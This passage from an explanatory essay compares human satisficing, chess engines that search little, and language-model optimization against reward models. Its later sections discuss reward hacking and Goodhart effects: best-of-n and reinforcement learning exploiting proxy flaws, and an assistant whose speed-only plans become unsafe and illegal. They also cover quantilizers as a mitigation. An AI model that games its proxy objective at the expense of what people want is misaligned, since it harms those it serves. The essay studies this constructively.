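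A single score can also hide differences between areas of life, even if it measures only one component. Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Maximize when valuable*, asked 315 students about their choices in six areas. Students who maximized about clothes tended to do so about travel too (a correlation of 0.68), but maximizing about food was only weakly correlated with maximizing in their studies (0.18). People tended to maximize more in the areas they valued more. Someone who is a maximizer on average may therefore take the first acceptable option in the choice a researcher wants to predict.

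### What they say, what they do and what they get

Most of these studies rely on people's own accounts of what they want and how they search. Such accounts call for caution, because the chess players said they were looking for a shorter mate while their eyes stayed on the familiar one. Harman, Weinhardt and Gonzalez (2018) compared questionnaires on maximizing with behaviour in decisions from experience, where people learn what the options pay by trying them. Their title states their conclusion: *Maximizing Scales Do Not Reliably Predict Maximizing Behavior in Decisions from Experience*.

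We can't tell how good someone's choice was from their answers about wanting the best or searching widely, even if those answers are accurate. Few studies measure the quality of the choice independently. Besides the job-search study, *Maximizing tendency predicts university adjustment and academic performance* (Li, Jia and Wang, 2023) followed 309 students in China from their first month at university until they graduated. Those with higher scores on the 13-statement Maximization Scale finished with slightly better grades, which the universities supplied. The correlation was 0.17, so the score accounted for about 3% of the variation in grades.

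Grades are a better measure of results than satisfaction, but this study again used the total score, which combines refusing to settle for second best with struggling to choose a video. Both could have contributed to the correlation. The researchers measured age, sex and confidence, but their analysis did not include students' grades from before university. Stronger students may have had higher standards from the start.

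Cheek and Schwartz also describe a 2010 study by Polman, who found that maximizers had more good and more bad outcomes. They suggest that someone who applies for more jobs will get more offers and more rejections. That is plausible, although the maximizers in the job-search study did not get significantly more offers. A count of good and bad outcomes also does not show how close someone came to the best available option.

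The job-search study and the study of grades measure results independently but combine the components of maximizing. Cheek and Ward separate the components but measure experiences and beliefs, so none of these studies compares each component separately with independently measured results.

An experiment could fill this gap by using options whose quality the researchers know, such as savings accounts that differ only in interest and fees. The researchers could tell half the participants to find the best account and the other half to find one that pays at least a certain amount. Within each half, they could show some people five accounts and others fifty, record which accounts each person looked at, and calculate how much less money the chosen account would earn after fees than the best of the fifty. If wanting the best helps only by making people look at more accounts, people who are made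 to examine the same five should choose equally well under either instruction.

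## How to judge machines that search little when they choose

Researchers can easily record both a game program's search and its result. They can also change how much the program searches without changing its knowledge, which they can't do with a person.

### From billions of positions to thousands

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described two types of chess program. Type A follows every line of play to a fixed depth, while type B follows only the lines that look promising. Shannon preferred type B, but programmers found it hard to write down what makes a move promising. Faster computers and alpha-beta pruning then favoured programs closer to type A for several decades.

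The best known of these was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in a three-minute move. According to VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, estimated that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. If that is roughly right, Kasparov lost narrowly to an opponent that examined hundreds of millions of times as many positions as he did.

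DeepMind's AlphaZero brought back something like Shannon's type B, using a neural network to pick out promising moves. It learned chess by playing against itself, and in 2017 it played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. ChessBase reported that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points by the Elo formula.

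In a longer match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, according to the chess website chess24. By then, DeepMind (2018) put AlphaZero's speed at 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish's at roughly 60 million. AlphaZero also won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. It lost with a thirtieth of the time, so even a program that needs little search can be given too little time to search.

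AlphaZero's network has two outputs. For any position, the *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates how the game will end. The program uses both in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Starting from the position on the board, it follows a line of moves through the positions it has already examined. Silver and colleagues (2018) explain that it favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not tried often.
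2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
3. The program uses the new value to update its averages for the moves that led there, and starts again from the top.

After a set number of these rounds, called simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The policy generates options and the value evaluates them. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, the procedure does not prove that the moves it neglected were worse.

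Comparing positions per second overstates how much less work AlphaZero does, because its network needs far more arithmetic to evaluate a position than Stockfish did at the time. That extra arithmetic gives AlphaZero better judgement of where to look. Such judgement can be hard to program by hand. *Learning to Play* notes that nobody managed to find good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from games.

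### Twenty-four years of Stockfish

If a good network lets a program search only a thousandth of the positions, a better one might let it play without a search tree at all. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. The labelling would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days, or 24 years.

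The researchers then trained neural networks to predict Stockfish's estimate from just the position and the move. The largest network has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To choose a move, the program does the following:

1. It lists every legal move.
2. For each move, the network divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bands and estimates how likely Stockfish's figure is to fall in each.
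3. The program averages over the bands to get one expected chance of winning for each move.
4. It plays the move with the highest average.

This is a *learned policy*, a rule trained to map a situation to a choice, so work done in training replaces search at the moment of choice. The program scores every legal move one step ahead, about 30 in a typical position, but never works through the opponent's replies. People often call such play "searchless" because its search has no depth, though it is exhaustive in width.

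Whether the program searches more or less than a human expert depends on what we count. Gobet's masters considered about three first moves, examined 58 positions and looked five plies ahead on average. The program considers ten times as many first moves, but evaluates about half as many positions and follows no line of play.

### 2895 against people, 2299 against programs

Ruoss and colleagues describe the largest network's play as "grandmaster level". In 174 games of blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, it reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Playing almost entirely against other programs on the same site, it reached only 2299. On a single scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299. The network was also rated 2299 in the researchers' own tournament between programs, but this doesn't confirm the lower figure, because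 they set the tournament's scale to match it.

One of the three possible reasons they suggest for the gap is that people and programs on Lichess seldom play each other, so a given rating may mean different things in the two groups. Another is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

The third reason is that the network is bad at finishing games. The researchers labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network rates a mate in three and a mate in five the same. It can switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. People tend to resign before this happens, but programs play on. To reduce the problem, the researchers used Stockfish. If the network gave all its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish did too, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.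 Stockfish, which searches, therefore chose some of the winning moves in the network's record.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling networks of this kind "grandmaster". They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits, which would be necessary to settle such a claim. The time limit matters because a person with more time can search further, while a learned policy would play the same move after an hour as after a second.

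Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of grandmaster-level play currently holds only against human opponents. Their result is strong evidence that a program can beat most people at blitz without following any line of play, but weak evidence about how it would do against a grandmaster with two hours on the clock.

### The same network with and without search

The tournament is more useful for comparing methods, because every pair of programs played 400 games. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Each had three versions. One played the policy's top move, another used the value output to compare the positions after each legal move, and the third ran a tree search of 400 simulations.

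| Program | How it chooses | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network's top move | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | Value network, on every legal move | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela | Policy network's top move | 2292 |
| Leela | Value network, on every legal move | 2418 |
| Leela | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Predicted value of every legal move | 2299 |
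| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds on each legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds on the whole position | 2935 |

Search makes a very large difference even when the network, and so the knowledge stored in it, stays the same. Leela gains 566 Elo points when it runs 400 simulations instead of playing its policy's first choice, so the searching version should score about 96% against the version that doesn't search. AlphaZero gains 693 points, for an expected score of about 98%.

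The two Stockfish entries show that how a program divides its search time among moves also matters. Both versions spend about 1.5 seconds on a typical position. The first has to split that time equally, giving each of 30 moves 50 milliseconds, even the obviously bad ones. The second can concentrate on the moves that matter, and it is rated 224 points higher. Part of this gap may come from the way the researchers ran the first version, which made its estimates less accurate for the moves it considered early.

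Thinking time would be a misleading measure of search here. On the same type of chip, the version of Leela that compares every legal move took an average of 117 milliseconds, and the version that runs 400 simulations took 116, even though their ratings are 440 points apart. The times were so close because the first version evaluated the moves one at a time.

When we compare different programs, we can't tell which is stronger just from how many positions each examines. Leela's policy examines one position and is rated 300 points above AlphaZero's value network, which examines about 30. But it is rated 178 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

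The evidence indicates that more search usually improves a given system's results, but the amount of search is a poor guide to which system gets better results when systems differ in knowledge. More search can fail to help when it brings in options that the system judges badly, or when the extra time leads to more oversights, as it may have done for van Opheusden and colleagues' players.

### Where the search went

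A network that plays well without searching can do so because of an enormous amount of earlier search. This is easy to see with Ruoss and colleagues' network, because Stockfish did the searching and the researchers recorded how long it took. AlphaZero and Leela do their own searching during training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela plays against itself, using tree search for every move. For each position in these games, training adjusts the policy to predict how the search divided its attempts among the legal moves, and the value to predict who won. The next search then starts with better guesses, so it produces better examples to learn from.

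Much of the computation goes into generating these games. According to VentureBeat, AlphaZero's chess training used 5,000 specialised chips for nine hours. A single chip would need about five years to do the same work.

Moving the work into training reduces the total computation if the program then makes enough choices. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to label 530 million positions. The network would have to choose about that many moves, or play some 13 million games of 40 moves each, to save as much Stockfish search as the labels required. This leaves out the computation used to train the network. For only a few games, running Stockfish would take less computation overall.

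The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't simply be looking up stored answers. What it learned carries over to new positions, much as a master's memory for patterns does, but not perfectly. The version of Stockfish that supplied the labels is rated 2711 in the tournament, 412 points above the network.

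Extra search in training also doesn't improve play at any fixed rate. In a test with a smaller network, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish half a second to label each move instead of a twentieth of a second. Puzzle accuracy was 83.3% with the longer searches and 84.0% with the shorter ones. Training on more games helped, and so did using a larger network once there were enough games to learn from.

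Leela's policy thus examines one position at the moment of choice, but it has learned to imitate millions of earlier searches.

### Looking ahead inside the network

Even at the moment of choice, a count of one position may leave out some of what the policy network computes. The network passes the position through a series of layers, and some of the calculations in these layers appear to concern future moves.

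Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such calculations in Leela's policy network. At each of its 15 layers, this network holds a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. They ran three kinds of test:

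- **Swapping numbers.** They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the follow-up move would land, the effect was on average enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Even the most sensitive of the squares with no special role had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.
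- **Blocking a connection.** One number controls how much information passes from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, was enough in more than a tenth of the puzzles to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.
- **Reading out the move.** They trained a small separate model to predict the follow-up move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

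The first two tests show that the network's choice depends on the information, while the third alone would show only that the information is present. But the researchers chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network uses look-ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's first move.

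Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer lines and found signs of the fifth and seventh plies, although the signal for the seventh was weak. He also studied positions with two promising lines. Disrupting the numbers for squares in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had represented both.

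Looking ahead correctly doesn't guarantee the right move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's policy would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They found thousands of puzzles where an intermediate layer had the solution but the full network played something else. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. The network usually replaced a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quiet one. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to weaken this preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

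This finding may partly explain why search helps so much when the network stays the same. In 97% of these failures, the network's value output gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it played. The network already contained the information needed to correct the mistake. The policy's first choice did not use that information, but comparing the positions one ply ahead would have.

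In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues studied a newer Leela network and found that it processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. In one of their examples, White can checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, so it would have played the capture. The researchers traced the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have won immediately.

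"Searchless" therefore means that no search runs outside the network, but the network still looks ahead internally. This look-ahead is more limited than a tree search. Every position passes through the same number of layers, so the network can't spend longer on a difficult one, while a tree search can continue for as long as the clock allows.

### Searchless play in 2026

DeepMind's network was probably not the best searchless player even in 2024. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network from DeepMind?* (2024), by the Leela Chess Zero project, compares the project's networks with DeepMind's on difficult puzzles. The project's newest policy network, which evaluated each position once, solved a larger share than DeepMind's, which scored every legal move. However, the project was testing its own product, and the two teams used different samples of puzzles.

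A tournament two years later supports the claim. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rated a Leela network of 191 million parameters on a scale that keeps DeepMind's largest network at 2299. The Leela network scored 2374 when it played its policy's top move, and 2466 when it used its value output to compare all the legal moves. The policy version needs about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for DeepMind's network. The margins of error on the ratings are nearly 40 points, so the policy version's 75-point lead over DeepMind's network is less secure than the value version's 167-point lead.

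Miłosz and colleagues then tried to improve the same network by letting it play against itself without any tree search. Their best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 8. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. They warn that even this small gain is probably an overestimate because they tried many versions and reported the best, another case of the optimizer's curse.

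The network is weakest in long forced sequences. The table shows how often the original version solved mating puzzles, which required keeping a forced mate at every move.

| Moves to mate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Extra training raised the figure for mate in four to about 81%. But better puzzle-solving does not necessarily mean better chess. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a general set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the highest in the study, while its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzle accuracy had been a proxy for winning games, and training on it directly made it a worse measure of playing strength.

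The strongest programs still search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position was rated 2935, about 470 points above the best searchless rating that Monroe and colleagues report. The gap is approximate because the ratings come from different tournaments, but it is too large for that alone to explain. Monroe and colleagues also used their network to guide tree search in the full Leela program. With it, Leela was more than 100 points stronger than with an older network of similar size, and went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess cup.

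## How selective search changes the risk from a flawed objective

A computer can easily check whether a chess program has won. Success in most other tasks is harder to check, so people rely on a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Puzzle accuracy was the proxy for the chess network that learned to solve more puzzles but lost 258 Elo points.

Under *Goodhart's law*, a proxy tends to stop tracking what people want once they optimize it hard. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The essay *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It also describes a scheme in colonial Hanoi that paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released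 the rats to breed and supply more tails.

A chooser who examines only a few options optimizes a proxy less strongly than one who examines many, if both draw their options from the same source. This may not hold if earlier training on the proxy has changed which options one of them draws.

### How the top score collects errors

Suppose a proxy score equals an answer's true quality plus an error. Quality can be 0, 1 or 2, the error can be −1, 0 or +1, and there are nine answers, one for each combination. The highest score, 3, goes to the answer with quality 2 and an error of +1. The errors average zero over all nine answers, but picking the top scorer selects the largest error along with the highest quality.

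If the errors are three times as large, the three overrated answers have the top scores of 5, 4 and 3, even though one of them has a quality of 0. The best accurately scored answer comes fourth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general rule for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. If the error averages zero, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is, on average,

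variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality then accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average 2.4 points better. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, quality's share falls to 20%, and an answer with the same score is on average only 0.6 points better.

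This is the optimizer's curse again. It doesn't make extra search harmful, because under the bell-curve rule a higher score always means higher expected quality.

More search does damage only if the proxy is wrong in places that a strong search will find. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may score longer answers higher even at lengths where extra words no longer help.

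In an invented example, a model's ordinary answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them correctly. But one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the proxy and scores 2, although its true value is −1. The table shows what happens when someone draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer exploits the flaw | Average score | Average true value |
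|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

The score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at around 20 draws and then falls. With the same source and proxy, someone who stops early is safer.

Using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, Gao and colleagues call the bell-curve case *regressional* Goodhart and the length case *extremal* Goodhart. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it, as when informative answers happen to be long and a system learns to pad its answers. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the system manipulates the proxy.

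### Draw many answers, or train the model to give one

Developers of language models often use a *reward model* as their proxy. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then use its score as the objective, and there are two common ways to push a language model towards high scores.

- In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a question, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.
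- In *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes many answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Afterwards, the model answers each question once.

*KL divergence* measures how far either method has moved the answers away from the original model's. Each answer has a ratio of its probability under the new system to its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the new system gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. If a system gives only answers that made up a tenth of the original model's output, each ten times as often as before, its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

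For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With 100 draws this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. The formula follows from how best-of-n changes each answer's probability. An answer that beats a share u of the original model's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives log n from the first factor and −(n − 1)/n from the second.

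In 2022, Gao and colleagues used both methods on models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores and called them "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model's answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

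Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the initial gain, and β the damage from optimizing further. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 draws and then tested it on up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. It predicted the results well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was milder.

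Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in the gold score, but it did not necessarily push the proxy harder. A model can change in ways that raise its KL divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly affect its behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning showed a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher.

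Like best-of-n sampling, the trained model can push the proxy score past the point where the gold score starts to fall, even though it examines only one answer and the largest best-of-n test examined 60,000. All the answers that the reward model scored in training shaped that one answer.

Developers can turn one method into the other. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several projects that train a model to reproduce the results of best-of-n sampling. In the invented example, developers could collect the top-scoring answer from each of many batches of 1,000 and train the model until it gives answers like these on its first attempt. The model would then write only one answer per question, and that answer would exploit the flaw 63% of the time.

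Search can also imitate training. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence, and the distribution of answers with the highest expected score after that penalty is known. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant of best-of-n that comes within 0.007 nats of this distribution, so its answers would be hard to distinguish from those of a model trained to reach it.

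### What later work has confirmed and changed

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n has turned out to be an upper limit. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half. However many answers the system draws, it can at most double the probability of the better one, so its KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats for 100 draws and keeps growing as the number of draws increases. It is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the same one hardly ever comes up twice. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper limit.

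Over-optimization has also appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for the truth. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n over-optimizes when n is large and the reward model's error is fixed.

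A higher proxy score can also accompany a worse choice when comparing different proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on best-of-n sampling with up to 405 draws, or about 5 nats. The standard reward model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored those answers lowest.

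The largest change concerns how much optimization a proxy can withstand. Gao and colleagues saw that reward models trained on more data withstood it better, but they found no clean rule for this relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the earlier design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test questions, they had 8,192 answers to choose from.

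In their theory, the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If K is 3.6 nats and there is plenty of data, the gain is at most about 2.7 standard deviations. Once K exceeds log(pM), further pressure can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are better. More data raises it only slowly. If pM grows from 100 to 10,000, log(pM) doubles and the limit rises by a factor of about 1.4.

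The experiments agreed with the predicted effect of data. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with the square root of log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about as well. The same pattern appeared for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, in which Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 answers as perfect training would have done, instead of training a model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used an artificial gold standard, so neither study can detect a mismatch between the gold scores and what people want.

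*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy breaks down. The new rule partly answers this by describing how that point should move as the data grows. But Aouad and colleagues had to look at the gold scores to find the peak in their experiments, and a developer with real users has no easily obtained equivalent.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) found that best-of-n sampling with a large n worked less well after reinforcement learning, and it offers a method that reduces this problem in coding tasks. The loss probably occurred because training had made the model's answers more alike, so each extra draw added less. If so, seeing little benefit from more draws doesn't show that the system optimizes weakly, since training may already have done most of the selecting.

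### Taxi, train or helicopter

Even when two choosers get the same proxy score, how they search can still matter, because it affects which options they consider. In one thought experiment, Alice, an executive who is late for a meeting in a nearby city, asks her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. He looks first at a taxi, which would take about 90 minutes, and then at a train, which would take 100 minutes including the wait. If he stopped there, Alice would take a taxi.

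But Bob is keen to impress her. A helicopter could get Alice to the hotel roof in 65 minutes. A driver who ignores the speed limit could make the whole trip in 60. If that driver takes Alice to the helicopter, the total falls to 57 minutes. It falls to under 55 if the helicopter picks her up from private land nearby. Eventually Bob considers clearing a street for a private jet and having a skydiving instructor jump with Alice onto the roof.

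Travel time was a proxy for what Alice wanted. She also wanted to arrive safely, legally and at a sensible price, but she didn't say so because she expected Bob to choose between a taxi and a train. Taxis and trains came to mind first because they are common, and they are common because they usually suit travellers well. Bob's first ideas therefore met many of Alice's unstated wishes, but his plans met fewer of those wishes as he moved further from his first ideas.

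Suppose that on a quiet day the taxi takes 60 minutes, the same as the speeding driver. The two options tie on the proxy, but Alice would much rather take the taxi. The earlier bell-curve rule quantifies this difference. If the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar options and 2 for unfamiliar ones, a familiar option that scores 3 points above average is on average 2.4 points better, while an unfamiliar one with the same score is only 0.6 points better.

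*Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* defends a similar approach in everyday life. For example, someone might reason that sugar tastes good only because the body needs fuel, and decide to live on olive oil and vitamin pills. The essay calls this dangerous because the theory may be wrong and traditional food has a much longer record. It recommends eating fruit in fairly normal ways and treating any unusual source of complex ingredients as a warning sign. But it concedes that this advice doesn't solve the problem of a system with unlimited power to optimize.

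*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also gives a mathematical argument for the safety of unambitious behaviour. It studies an agent that knows its surroundings thoroughly and chooses whatever leads to the outcome with the highest proxy score. Under the paper's assumptions, this tends to end in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want, while simple or random behaviour is safe. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, but a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary score might rearrange the world to achieve it. In this model, limiting capability to the right level avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

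These arguments show that it can be safer to stay near ordinary options, but not that it is safer to examine fewer options. Bob considered only about half a dozen plans, whereas an assistant who compared 50 taxi and train bookings would have searched much more without ever suggesting anything strange.

In the bell-curve example too, the chooser who examines more options gets the better result. A chooser who draws options at random until one scores at least 3 points above average needs about 270 draws among the familiar options but only about 11 among the unfamiliar ones, because large errors make high scores common there.

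A good source of options can also become a bad one if the proxy shapes it. Imagine another assistant who has spent ten years earning bonuses for speed alone. The speeding driver is the first option he thinks of, and he books that driver at once. He has examined only one option, and it is familiar to him because it scored well on the proxy.

Reinforcement learning can do the same to a language model. Before this training, the model's answers resemble text that people wrote, which gives some protection, as Bob's first ideas did for Alice. The training then changes which answers come up first, and a penalty on KL divergence only limits how far they move. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

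Selective search therefore protects against a flawed proxy only if something other than the proxy has shaped the options. Even then, the options have to suit the circumstances. Alice's habit of taking a taxi is sensible, but it won't help her if the road is flooded.

### A random choice from the top tenth

Some designs try to keep the protection that ordinary options give while still improving on them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces one by the researcher Jessica Taylor, who published it in 2016. Her example of the problem is a system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. She proposed replacing such a maximizer with a *quantilizer*, which works like this:

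1. Choose a trusted baseline, meaning a source of actions that are mostly harmless, such as what people would ordinarily do.
2. Rank the baseline's actions by the proxy objective.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by how often the baseline would take each action.
4. Pick one of these at random, in the same proportions as the baseline.

*When to use quantilization* gives the definition and the guarantee that Taylor proved. With q = 0.1, each action that survives step 3 becomes ten times as likely as it was under the baseline, and every other action becomes impossible. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that the designers never thought of.

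In the earlier example, where one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw, the results are as follows.

| Choice | Chance of exploiting the flaw | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 0.93 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 100% | −1.00 |

*Goodhart's Curse* doubts that a system can apply so little optimization pressure and still do much better than chance. In this example the 0.1-quantilizer does, but only because most of the top tenth really is good. With q = 0.001, everything in the top 0.1% exploits the flaw, so the quantilizer is as bad as a maximizer.

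A quantilizer's guarantee is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. Suppose the baseline takes a disastrous action once in a million choices, and a new system takes it once in a hundred but otherwise behaves as before. The new system's KL divergence from the baseline is about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2 sampling, yet the disaster is 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer could cause an increase that large only if q were 0.0001 or smaller.

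Taylor also proved that no rule with a quantilizer's guarantee against every possible harm gets a higher expected proxy score. As *Explained simply quantilizers* explains, this means that designers who know only that the baseline's expected harm is limited can't do better than a quantilizer.

According to the same explanation, drawing N actions from the baseline and keeping the best is simpler and almost as good. Best-of-10 makes no action more than ten times as likely, so it has the same limit on harm as a 0.1-quantilizer. On average, its choice is about 9% of the way down the baseline's ranking, compared with 5% for the quantilizer. The limit applies only if the ten draws come from the trusted baseline. Drawing from a model already trained on the proxy does not guarantee the same limit on harm relative to the original model.

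A quantilizer limits how extreme its choice is, but not how much it searches. It could rank ten million travel plans, then pick one at random from the best million. That is far more searching than Bob did, but if the ten million plans are typical of what travel agents book, Alice will probably end up in a fast taxi or on a well-timed train.

The baseline is also the quantilizer's main weakness. It has to be safe enough that a tenfold or hundredfold increase in its harm is still acceptable, and varied enough to include actions better than its average. A very accurate imitation of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer little to choose from.

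Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes six choices, each can multiply the probability of a particular action by ten, so a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as under the baseline. To keep the limit at ten for the whole sequence, the designers would have to rank complete six-step plans from the baseline.

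## How to test the argument from human satisficing to AI

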